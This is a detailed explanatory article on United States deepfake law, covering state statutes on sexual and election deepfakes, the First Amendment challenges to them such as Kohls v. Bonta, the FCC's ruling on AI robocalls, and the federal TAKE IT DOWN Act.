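# United States deepfake law: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the DEFIANCE Act and state statutes

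## The first state laws and the constitutional limits on them, 2019 to 2023

A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered by software, that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Congress and the state legislatures have written separate rules for sexual images, election media, cloned voices in phone calls and unauthorised replicas of people, but the United States has no general law on deepfakes. California, Texas and Virginia enacted the first state laws in 2019, according to *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025), which analysed 319 state bills. Congress passed its first criminal law on the subject, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025.

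Legislators were concerned about two harms that existing law covered poorly. One was fake pornography, in which software puts the face of an actress, a former partner or a classmate on a naked body. The other was a fake video of a candidate, released too late in a campaign for anyone to correct it.

Defamation law lets a person sue over a false statement of fact that damages their reputation. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. If the suit is over a deepfake of a candidate, a verdict comes long after election day. A sexual image on a website that advertises its contents as fake arguably states no fact. Copyright doesn't protect a person's face, and the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it.

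The existing laws that came closest to covering sexual deepfakes were the "revenge porn" laws, which Minnesota and 46 other states had by 2020. These laws punish the sharing of nonconsensual intimate images, meaning nude or sexual images of an identifiable person shared without that person's consent. Legislators drafted them with real photographs in mind. Minnesota's § 617.261, which the Minnesota Supreme Court quoted in *State v. Casillas* (2020), applies only where the depicted person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone made or obtained the image. Someone who copies a portrait from a public profile and generates a naked body beneath it has not violated that expectation. The Texas law of the time had a similar element and covered pictures of a person with "the person's intimate parts exposed", but the intimate parts in a fabricated picture are either another person's or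 not real.

### The constitutional rules

The First Amendment bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, and pictures and videos count as speech. A law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. Texas courts treat a law as content-based if an official has to look at what a communication contains to know whether it broke the law. Courts presume such laws invalid and apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive means of pursuing it. Nearly every deepfake statute is content-based by the Texas test, because an official has to watch a video to know whether the statute forbids it.

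The First Amendment does not protect a few kinds of speech, including obscenity, defamation, fraud, true threats and child pornography, but falsehood alone is not one of them. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military medal. The four-justice plurality accepted that government may punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm, as fraud and defamation do, but held that the ordinary remedy for a false statement is a true one. A legislature therefore has to identify an injury that deepfakes cause and cannot ban them merely because they are untrue.

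The Constitution also protects parody. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which the preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe sex with his mother. The Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress caused by such a piece without showing that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice. No reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact. The rule is harder to apply to deepfakes because some viewers will believe a realistic clip that its maker meant as a joke.

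Section 230, a 1996 federal provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. It overrides inconsistent state law, including criminal law, but does not affect federal criminal law. The early state statutes therefore targeted the people who make or post deepfakes. California later tried to make large platforms block election deepfakes, but a federal judge held the law pre-empted as applied to two of them, X Corp. and Rumble, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

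A defendant can raise these questions after being charged, as happened in all three state cases discussed below. A speaker can also sue before the law is enforced and ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case is decided. The speaker must show that they are likely to win, that they would suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour it. In speech cases, the likelihood of winning usually decides the outcome, because courts treat even a short loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable harm.

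### What the early statutes forbid

Virginia's § 18.2-386.2 had punished the malicious spreading or sale of nude images since 2014. The Virginia General Assembly's *Unlawful dissemination or sale of images of another; penalty* (2019) extended the definition of a victim to anyone "whose image was used in creating, adapting, or modifying" a picture, so long as the maker meant to depict an actual person and that person is recognisable. The offender must act maliciously and with intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, which leaves a gap for a stranger who sells fakes for money and never contacts the woman in them. The section also doesn't punish making a fake without passing it on. The current Code of Virginia section, under the same title, exempts internet providers from responsibility for other people's content and, since 2024, also covers obscene images that expose none of the listed body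 parts. The Code's *Civil action for unlawful creation of image of another* gives victims a private right of action, so they can sue for compensatory and punitive damages whether or not prosecutors have charged anyone.

California relied on civil suits alone. AB 602, now § 1708.86 of its Civil Code, lets people sue over sexually explicit material digitally altered so that they appear to perform in it. The victim can sue anyone who created and disclosed the material and knew or should have known that the victim had not consented, or anyone who disclosed someone else's work knowing that there was no consent. Material of political or newsworthy value is exempt. A disclaimer that the scene is fake is not a defence, which matters a good deal to the constitutional argument. AB 621 has since widened liability.

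Texas did not regulate sexual deepfakes until 2023, when the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1361* created Penal Code § 21.165. Knowingly producing such a video without the consent of the person it appeared to show was an offence, even if the maker never distributed it. But the definition, taken from the state's 2019 election law, covered only "a video, created with the intent to deceive", so it excluded still images, and the maker of an openly labelled fake could argue that there was no intent to deceive anyone. In 2025, *S.B. No. 441* changed "video" to "media", redefined the term as a visual depiction made or altered by software or other technical means, and added civil liability and a higher criminal penalty.

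Under § 255.004(d) of the Texas *Election Code*, added in 2019, a person commits an offence if they create a deepfake video and cause it to be published within 30 days of an election, intending to injure a candidate or influence the result. Both acts are required, so someone who only reposts another person's fake does not commit the offence. The clause does not cover audio or still images, so a cloned voice in a phone call would not count.

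California's AB 730, also passed in 2019, covered audio and images as well as video. It barred distributing materially deceptive media of a candidate within 60 days of an election with actual malice and intent to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive a voter. Distributors could avoid liability by labelling the item as manipulated, and satire and parody were exempt. The candidate had to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence. The legislature originally set the law to expire in 2023 but later extended it to 2027.

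Minnesota addressed election and sexual deepfakes in a single 2023 act. Section 609.771 made it a crime to disseminate a deepfake within 90 days before an election, without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. WashU Law's *Political Media* notes that the ban applies with or without disclosure. In 2024 the legislature replaced "reasonably should know" with reckless disregard as the minimum fault, tied the time limits to party conventions and absentee voting, and added forfeiture of office. X Corp. and others have challenged the law in federal court. The act's other two sections cover sexual deepfakes, with a crime in § 617.262 and a civil claim in § 604.32.

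The table gives each law as first enacted, apart from Virginia's civil remedy, which sits in a separate section of its code.

| Law | Forbidden act | Required state of mind | Time window | Penalty or remedy | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia § 18.2-386.2 (2019) | Spreading or selling a nude image, real or fabricated | Malice; intent to coerce, harass or intimidate | None | Up to 12 months in jail, $2,500 fine | Prosecutors; victims under § 8.01-40.4 |
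| Texas Election Code § 255.004(d) (2019) | Creating a deepfake video and causing its publication | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the result | 30 days before an election | Up to a year in jail, $4,000 fine | Prosecutors |
| California AB 730 (2019) | Distributing unlabelled deceptive media of a candidate | Actual malice; intent to harm reputation or deceive voters | 60 days before an election | Injunction, damages, legal fees | The candidate |
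| California AB 602 (2019) | Disclosing fabricated sexual material | Knowledge of non-consent; for creators, "should have known" suffices | None | $1,500 to $30,000 in statutory damages, up to $150,000 with malice | The depicted person |
| Texas Penal Code § 21.165 (2023) | Producing or distributing a sexual deepfake video | Knowledge; intent to deceive | None | Up to a year in jail, $4,000 fine | Prosecutors |
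| Minnesota § 609.771 (2023) | Disseminating a deepfake without consent | Knew or should have known it was fake; intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | 90 days before an election | Up to 90 days in jail, $1,000 fine; five years for some repeat offences | Prosecutors; for injunctions, also the depicted person or an injured candidate |
| Minnesota § 617.262 (2023) | Disseminating a sexual deepfake of an identifiable person | Intent to disseminate; knew or should have known it was fake | None | Gross misdemeanor; felony if aggravated | Prosecutors |
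| Minnesota § 604.32 (2023) | Disseminating a sexual deepfake without consent | As for § 617.262 | None | Damages, profits, civil penalty up to $100,000 | The depicted person |

Other states were slow to follow with election deepfake laws. Minnesota and Washington passed theirs in 2023, according to MultiState's *How AI Deepfakes in Elections Are Prompting New State Laws*, and only five states had such laws before 2024, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Ballotpedia's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026) reported at the end of July 2026 that 48 states had enacted laws on sexual deepfakes and 33 on political ones. States passed 87 percent of all these laws in 2024 or later.

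Counts of state election deepfake laws differ slightly. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 states in July 2026. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026), using figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted 29 with laws in effect, plus California and Hawaii, where courts have permanently blocked the laws. Ballotpedia counts enacted laws, including some no longer in force. Most of these states permit political deepfakes that carry a disclosure, but MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as exceptions.

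The enactment of these laws is much better documented than their use. Ballotpedia and MultiState describe suits to block election laws but no prosecution under the 2019 Texas clause. Both follow bills more closely than local criminal dockets, so the lack of a reported case is weak evidence that prosecutors have never used the clause. The best-documented prosecutions in these states, which also produced the leading rulings, concerned real photographs and videos.

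### From real images to fabricated ones

Michael Casillas used a former girlfriend's password to obtain a video of her having sex with another man, sent it to 44 people and posted it online. A trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison. On appeal, the state asked the Minnesota Supreme Court to declare substantial invasions of privacy a new category of unprotected speech. The court refused, and it also rejected the claim that the law he was convicted under reached only obscenity or other unprotected speech, because an ordinary nude photograph is not obscene. It still upheld the law, assuming without deciding that strict scrutiny applied.

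The compelling interest was preventing harm to victims, which included post-traumatic stress, depression, suicide and the loss of job opportunities when employers found nude pictures of applicants online. The court held that the law was narrow enough because it defined the images precisely, required intentional dissemination without consent, included seven exemptions and covered only private matters, where First Amendment protection is weaker.

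The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, reached a similar result in *Ex Parte Jordan Bartlett Jones* (2021) but put more weight on privacy. It held that the Texas law was plainly content-based and that sexual privacy was a compelling interest. It added that victims "cannot counterspeak their way out" of the violation, so the remedy of more speech discussed in *Alvarez* would not help them. The law attached no mental state to the victim's lack of consent, so the court had to save it by reading in a requirement that the defendant knew of the lack of consent or recklessly disregarded the risk. Under that reading, someone who receives an intimate picture with no sign that its subject wanted it kept private is not guilty.

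The court did not publish its opinion in *Jones*, and under Texas rules unpublished opinions have no precedential value. A concurring judge stressed this point with some irritation in the Texas Court of Appeals' *Ex parte Julie Ann Fairchild-Porche*. Lower courts still follow *Jones*. In a later appeal from a 365-day sentence under the same version of the law, the Texas Court of Appeals (2023) treated the constitutional question as settled.

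Neither court considered a fabricated image, and the privacy reasoning applies only partly to fakes. The Texas judges called it an intolerable invasion to expose material that its subject reasonably expected to stay private, but a fake reveals nothing true about the person and so exposes no such material. The expectation-of-privacy element, which helped to narrow both statutes, therefore does not apply. The victim of a fake can also truthfully deny that it shows her, unlike a woman in a genuine video.

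The Minnesota court's account of harm applies much better to deepfakes. An employer who finds explicit pictures under an applicant's name may never ask whether they are genuine. Classmates can keep sharing a picture after the victim denies it is real, and the victim is humiliated whether or not they believe it. Legislators can also keep most of the features that made the older laws narrow, including consent, intent, precise definitions and exemptions for matters of public interest.

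Cases about children provide some precedent for upholding state laws against sexual deepfakes of adults. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court protected wholly virtual child pornography but distinguished altered pictures of real children, because those affect the children's interests. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), the defendant had put a girl's face on an adult's body in such a picture. A federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the prosecution because of the harm to the girl, though no child had taken part in a sexual act. Courts give the state more room to protect children than adults, so *Anderson* supports the adult laws but does not settle whether they are valid.

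The reasoning probably extends to a realistic sexual fake of a private person, more because the fake injures the person than because it invades their privacy. The state's case is strongest when viewers would believe the image is real, because the wrong then resembles defamation, which *Alvarez* left open to punishment. It is harder to justify punishing a labelled fake, which reveals no secret and need not deceive anyone. The state has to argue that its law protects a person's control over the sexual use of their own likeness. California relies on this less tested argument when it refuses to accept a disclaimer as a defence.

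### The Texas election clause after *Stafford*

Election laws are harder to defend because they restrict speech about candidates, which receives the strongest protection. In *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford* (2024), the Texas court struck down § 255.004(b) on its face. The subsection forbids representing that a campaign communication comes from "a source other than its true source". Prosecutors had used it to charge Stafford, a Democratic activist, over text messages that appeared to come from a Republican or conservative campaign. The judges accepted that Texas has a compelling interest in preventing deception that damages elections, but the subsection covered true statements as well as false ones, did not require that the misstatement matter to anyone, and threatened parody and pen names. A neighbouring section already punished people who misrepresent their identity.

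Dissenting in *Ex Parte John Morgan Stafford*, Yeary (2024) argued that a court must read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional where it can. The same court had done so three years earlier with a statute on intimate images.

The ruling did not affect the deepfake clause, which is subsection (d) of the same section. The clause was still in the code with its 2019 wording in August 2026. A 2025 bill in the Texas Legislature would have extended it to images, audio and text, but the code contains no such change.

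It is unclear whether the clause would survive a challenge of its own. It avoids the main fault of subsection (b) because it covers only videos that are made to deceive and show events that never happened. The state had argued that a correction may come too late in a campaign, and the court conceded that counterspeech might not have been an adequate substitute for the law it struck down. The state's argument is stronger for a fake video in the last 30 days. However, the clause has the same broad intent element, to "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election", and the judges described influencing elections as the essence of political speech. It does not require that the fake be material, and it has no express exemption for parody. Speakers also cannot comply by adding a label, so Texas would have to explain why a labeling rule, the milder option most other states have chosen,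 would not be enough.

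## Election deepfakes: the FCC ruling and the court cases, 2024 to 2026

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters answered phone calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. The calls told voters to stay home from the primary, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). New Hampshire had no election deepfake law at the time.

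The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, responded within three weeks by interpreting an existing law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) of 1991, instead of writing a new rule. The TCPA restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define the phrase. In a declaratory ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), the FCC concluded that a voice generated by AI is artificial. A caller cannot avoid the restrictions by having a live agent control the voice, as Inside Global Tech explains in *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

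*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, notes that robocalls with AI-generated voices remain legal if they meet the same conditions as other artificial or prerecorded calls. The FCC (2024) therefore overstated its ruling when it announced that it had made such voices illegal in robocalls. The main condition is that the person called has given prior express consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing. Emergency calls are exempt, as are a small number of non-commercial calls to home landlines, including political ones. A campaign can therefore clone its own candidate's voice and call supporters who have agreed to such calls. The TCPA applies to honest and dishonest calls alike, so the FCC does not have to judge whether a political message is true.

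Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue for $500 per call or their actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law knowingly or willfully. At $500 each, damages for 10,000 calls would total $5 million. State attorneys general can also sue.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers, arranged the calls. Kramer said he wanted to warn people about AI. The FCC fined him $6 million in September 2024, but under a different law, for displaying someone else's phone number rather than for the fake voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted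 him on every count.

The FCC's reading of the TCPA is also less secure than it was in 2024. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute about faxed advertisements, the Supreme Court held that trial courts hearing TCPA suits must interpret the Act themselves. They owe the FCC's view respect but need not follow it. A judge could now decide that a cloned voice is not "artificial", though that seems unlikely, since a voice produced by software is artificial in the ordinary sense.

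### California's three laws of 2024

California went further and regulated the content of election deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on 17 September 2024. AB 2839 applies to people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655 applies to the platforms that host it. AB 2355 is a narrower labelling law that requires political committees to disclose when they have used AI to generate or substantially alter an advertisement. The state's campaign finance regulator enforces it.

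Newsom had in mind a video that Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published on 26 July 2024. In "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY", a clone of the vice president's voice narrates a campaign ad, describing Harris as a diversity hire and a pupil of the "deep state". Elon Musk shared it, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal. Kohls sued on the day the bills became law.

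The table applies AB 2839 to the video, using the statutory wording in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024).

| Element of AB 2839 | Kohls's video |
|---|---|
| Someone knowingly distributes it "with malice" | Met. Malice here means knowing that the content is false or being reckless about it, and Kohls knew Harris had not said the words. Nearly every parodist would meet this test. |
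| It is an advertisement or other election communication | Met. It imitates a campaign ad and concerns a candidate in the coming election. |
| A reasonable person would take it for an authentic record | Disputed. The voice is realistic, but the title says "PARODY" and the script is absurd. |
| It shows a candidate saying something they did not say | Met. |
| It is reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects | Probably met, though some viewers might like Harris better for it. |
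| Distribution falls within 120 days before an election | Met for the November 2024 election, but the law took effect seven weeks after the first post, so only later distribution could count. |
| Exemption for satire or parody that carries the required label | Not met. The label must stay on screen throughout, in text at least as large as the largest text in the video. A title does not count. |

If a court found that the disputed element was met, Kohls could face suits from the candidate, from officials and from anyone who had received the video. Recipients could claim damages and legal fees, and could also sue people who only republished the video.

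### The rulings on AB 2839

Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary injunction on 2 October 2024. California had argued that AB 2839 punishes knowing falsehoods that cause real harm, which *Alvarez* permits. Mendez disagreed, because the law required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and counted harm as indefinite as damage to a candidate's electoral prospects. He suggested that even an AI-generated estimate of voter turnout might break the law if it made people doubt an election result. He wrote that defamation and privacy law already gave injured people a remedy, and that political falsehoods could be answered with more speech.

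Mendez left in force one provision, which he thought reasonable, requiring candidates who publish altered audio of themselves to disclose the alteration at the beginning, at the end and at two-minute intervals. He also wrote that labelling rules could be constitutional if the state drew them narrowly enough. California did not appeal the injunction, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a timeline by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

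The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the commentator Kelly Chang Rickert had joined the case by the time of the final judgment on 29 August 2025. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Mendez, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, held that AB 2839 discriminates in three ways. It singles out speech about elections. It discriminates by viewpoint, because it punishes a fake that hurts a candidate but allows one that flatters them. It also treats speakers differently, since candidates who alter footage of themselves need only add a label, and broadcasters and websites are exempt from damages.

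These features triggered strict scrutiny. California met the first half of that test because Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the Biden robocall as an example.

The state failed on the second half because it had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. Mendez listed several: California could punish only falsehoods that actually interfere with voting, intimidate voters, or misstate when, where or how to vote; it could let only the injured candidate sue; or it could pay for public education about AI. The state's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. The challengers' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts, and to X's chatbot Grok.

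California's other main defence was that the law does not cover genuine parody, because parody is not presented as an authentic record. This was hard to maintain because the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real, and viewers had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real footage. When Mendez asked at oral argument whether the Harris video broke the law, the state's lawyer took no position.

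The state also described the parody label as a modest disclosure, like those in campaign finance law, which courts review less strictly. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the label forces satirists to speak a message they would not choose, and in Kohls's case it would have filled the screen. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". When California offered to drop the type-size rule, Mendez replied that the state would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful, non-humorous fakes. He used similar reasoning to reject the audio rule he had left in place in 2024.

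Mendez also found AB 2839 too vague to give speakers fair notice. He gave the example of a fake in which a candidate calls for open borders. It might please the candidate's base and repel everyone else, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the campaign.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief supporting California. It compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and misusing a person's likeness, which courts have long accepted. The comparison works well for a fake that deceives viewers into thinking a candidate said something they didn't. But EPIC conceded that AB 2839 "sweeps more broadly" than those laws. Its argument would better support a statute that covered only realistic impersonation and allowed only the person impersonated to sue.

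The weakest part of the judgment is its reliance on corrections. Mendez quoted evidence that platforms are adopting fact-checking tools, but it does not show that the tools reach voters in time, and no one can reply publicly to a phone call. However, strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state, and AB 2839 had defects that better evidence about deepfakes could not have cured. The clearest is that it restricted harmful fakes but not flattering ones.

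The final order is narrower than many accounts suggest. The 2024 injunction had barred state officials from enforcing almost all of AB 2839 against anyone, but the 2025 order protects only the named plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had restricted broader injunctions two months earlier, in *Trump v. CASA*. The order also binds only the attorney general, the secretary of state and those acting with them. A candidate or viewer could still try to sue someone else under AB 2839, although the defendant could cite a strong precedent. In January 2026, a federal judge in Hawaii also ruled against that state's election deepfake law, in *The Babylon Bee v. Lopez*.

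### AB 2655 and the Ninth Circuit appeal

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), it covers platforms with at least a million California users and works through complaints. A platform must give Californians an easy way to report deceptive election media and must answer each report within 36 hours. It must remove a covered deepfake of a candidate within 72 hours if the deepfake was posted in the 120 days before an election. It must label similar material posted earlier, up to six months before the vote. It must also use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove copies. Candidates, officials and government lawyers can seek a court order against a platform that does not comply.

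No one can use AB 2655 to sue a platform for removing too much, so a platform that is unsure about a post has good reason to delete it. Platforms will often be unsure, because the law exempts satire without defining it and at least 866 people count as candidates in the 2026 elections alone.

Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025 that Section 230 overrides AB 2655. Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if the claim is brought against an online service, treats the service as a publisher, and concerns content that someone else provided. California disputed only whether AB 2655 treats platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it does, because publishers decide what to take down and adding a label is similar to editing. The reporting rule depends on the removal and labeling duties, so Section 230 overrides it too. The reporting rule also conflicted with a separate part of Section 230 that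 protects services when they give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

On 20 August 2025, Mendez permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X Corp. and the video platform Rumble, on Section 230 grounds alone. Eight days later he approved an agreement in which the state promised the content creators not to enforce the law against any online service that Section 230 covers. He therefore never decided whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment. Two differing accounts of the outcome are each partly right. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reported that Mendez had ruled for both the platforms and the creators. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute writes that the court did not address the law, because California had agreed not to enforce it.

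California appealed on 19 September 2025. The appeal, No. 25-6138 in the Ninth Circuit, concerns AB 2655 and not the judgment against AB 2839. The state filed its opening brief in January 2026 and makes three arguments, which X Corp. quotes and disputes:

- AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so it does not treat them as publishers.
- Platforms need only respond to reports and do not have to monitor what users post.
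- Any penalty arises from breaking a statute and not from a publishing decision.

The first and third arguments are too broad, because they would let a state escape Section 230 entirely by ordering platforms to remove a post and then describing the order as a duty to obey the law. The second has more support. In *HomeAway.com v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit let a city penalise rental websites for processing unlawful bookings, partly because the sites did not have to monitor or remove listings. AB 2655, however, does require removal. A California Senate committee warned before the vote that the bill would probably face a Section 230 challenge.

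In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), Rumble and the creators argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, for many of the reasons that defeated AB 2839, which would give the Ninth Circuit a second reason to affirm. The free-speech group FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom filed a brief supporting them. The Hamilton Lincoln timeline lists no decision, and its latest filings date from March 2026. If the court affirms on Section 230 alone, its ruling will protect platforms in other western states but will not help the people who make the videos.

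### Minnesota's law remains enforceable

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's § 609.771, which makes it a crime to spread certain election deepfakes. He sued in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who shares such videos. As written, Minnesota's law is the harsher of the two because it carries jail time and has no labelling option. But the trial judge refused a preliminary injunction, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed on 9 February 2026 in *Kohls v. Ellison*.

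The refusal rested on standing and delay, not free speech. Kohls lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The Minnesota law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and Kohls labels his videos as parody, so he faced no credible threat of prosecution. Franson waited 16 months after the law's enactment to sue, which undercut her claim that she urgently needed protection.

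Kohls won in California and lost in Minnesota with the same kind of video. California did not contest his standing and at first argued that voters might believe the Harris video. Its law, AB 2839, also expressly mentioned satire and required a label in a form that Kohls had not used. Minnesota had a stronger position because his own label arguably protected him under its statute.

X Corp. brought a separate case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*, in April 2025. The company argues that Section 230 overrides the Minnesota law and that the law is vague and violates the First Amendment. Neither case has produced a ruling that § 609.771 satisfies the First Amendment. The law is enforceable because no court has issued an order against it. To defend the law, Minnesota would have to answer much of the reasoning in the California judgment and also explain why a label is not enough.

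### The 2026 midterms

By one count, campaigns in the November 2026 midterms spent $187 million promoting ads with AI-generated material, Nieman Lab reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026).

More than 70 percent of a sample of 220 videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose its use, according to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (October 2026). Most of the missing labels were not necessarily violations. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, and many state laws apply only to a realistic fake of a candidate shown close to an election. Others were full deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Whether the Texas clause could cover such a video depends on its makers' intent and when they published it.

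No state is known to have enforced an election deepfake law against any of these ads, though a complaint to a local prosecutor or a small civil suit could easily have gone unreported, and some cases may still be brought. Much of the advertising fell outside the laws' definitions or time limits. Where a law applied, an official had to act within weeks against a well-funded campaign that could cite the California judgment in its defence.

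## The TAKE IT DOWN Act: from enactment in 2025 to enforcement in 2026

Congress has passed no law on election deepfakes, but it passed one on sexual deepfakes almost unanimously. The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 in April, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law*. President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. Its Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. More than 100 organisations, including Microsoft, endorsed it, according to the National Association of Attorneys General article *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* (2025).

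The Act makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, whether real or fabricated. This prohibition took effect immediately. Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required covered platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Victims could already sue in federal court under a 2022 law, but it was unsettled whether that law covered fabricated images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress.

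### What the criminal half forbids

Under the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), prosecutors in a case about a fake of an adult must prove that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish a digital forgery of an identifiable person. They must also prove four further elements:

- The person did not consent to the publication.
- The person did not voluntarily expose what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
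- What the image shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause the person psychological, financial or reputational harm.

For a real image, prosecutors must instead show that the defendant knew or should have known that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy when someone took or obtained the image. Congress left out that requirement for forgeries, so the Act can apply even if the maker copied the face from a public profile. Because actual harm is enough, the Act can also cover a stranger who sells fakes without any malice toward the victim. Virginia's 2019 law probably would not cover that seller.

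A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered by software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not tell from an authentic one. The Act borrows its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law, which covers exposed intimate body parts and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake that shows someone in underwear is generally not covered. The definition reproduced by Grand River Solutions (2025) includes images made in a public place only if the person did not voluntarily display the content or did not consent to the sexual conduct.

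It is less clear whether the Act covers labelled fakes. A defendant could argue that a caption reading "fake" is part of what a reasonable person views. Prosecutors could reply that the test concerns the picture, not the words around it. The prosecutors' reading fits the wording better, because the Act compares one "visual depiction" with another. A label inside the picture would be harder for them to dismiss.

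When the person depicted is under 18, prosecutors do not have to prove harm, a lack of consent or a lack of public concern. They must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The Act excludes images that qualify as child pornography or as obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, because older federal laws already punish those more heavily.

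The Act also makes it a crime to threaten publication in order to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. This clause does not expressly require that the forgery already exist.

| Offence | Adult depicted | Minor depicted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real image or a digital forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a digital forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

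Courts can add a fine. After a conviction for publication, they must also order restitution to the victim and forfeiture of the proceeds and any personal property used in the crime.

The exceptions cover police and intelligence work, reports of unlawful content, disclosures meant to help the person depicted, and good-faith disclosures for legal proceedings, medicine or education. People may also publish images of themselves. The Act has no separate exception for news or parody, so in adult cases both depend on the public-concern element for protection.

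The Act does not make it an offence to create a forgery and keep it, or to supply the software. It also does not define "publish". The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could read the word as making something generally known, which would exclude sending a fake to one person in a direct message. One federal court has read publishing more broadly, in a case about Twitter's direct messages, but it was interpreting a different section. Judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a defendant who sent a fake to only one person would have a serious argument.

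### The 48-hour removal duty

A website or app is a covered platform if it serves the public and primarily provides a forum for content from its users. A site that regularly publishes or hosts nonconsensual intimate images also counts, whoever supplies them. The Act exempts broadband providers, email, and services whose content is mostly chosen by the provider, such as a news site with a comment section.

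A valid removal request must be in writing and contain:

- the signature, which can be electronic, of the person depicted or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication is not consensual, with any information that helps to show this
- contact details

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies". Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the meaning of "reasonable efforts" as still uncertain. A cropped or recoloured version is arguably not identical, and the Act does not require platforms to block later uploads.

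The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces this half of the Act. It can enforce it even against nonprofit organisations, which it does not usually regulate. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. Under the FTC's general statute, each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation, so a platform that left one image up for ten days past the deadline could owe as much as $530,880. Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act.

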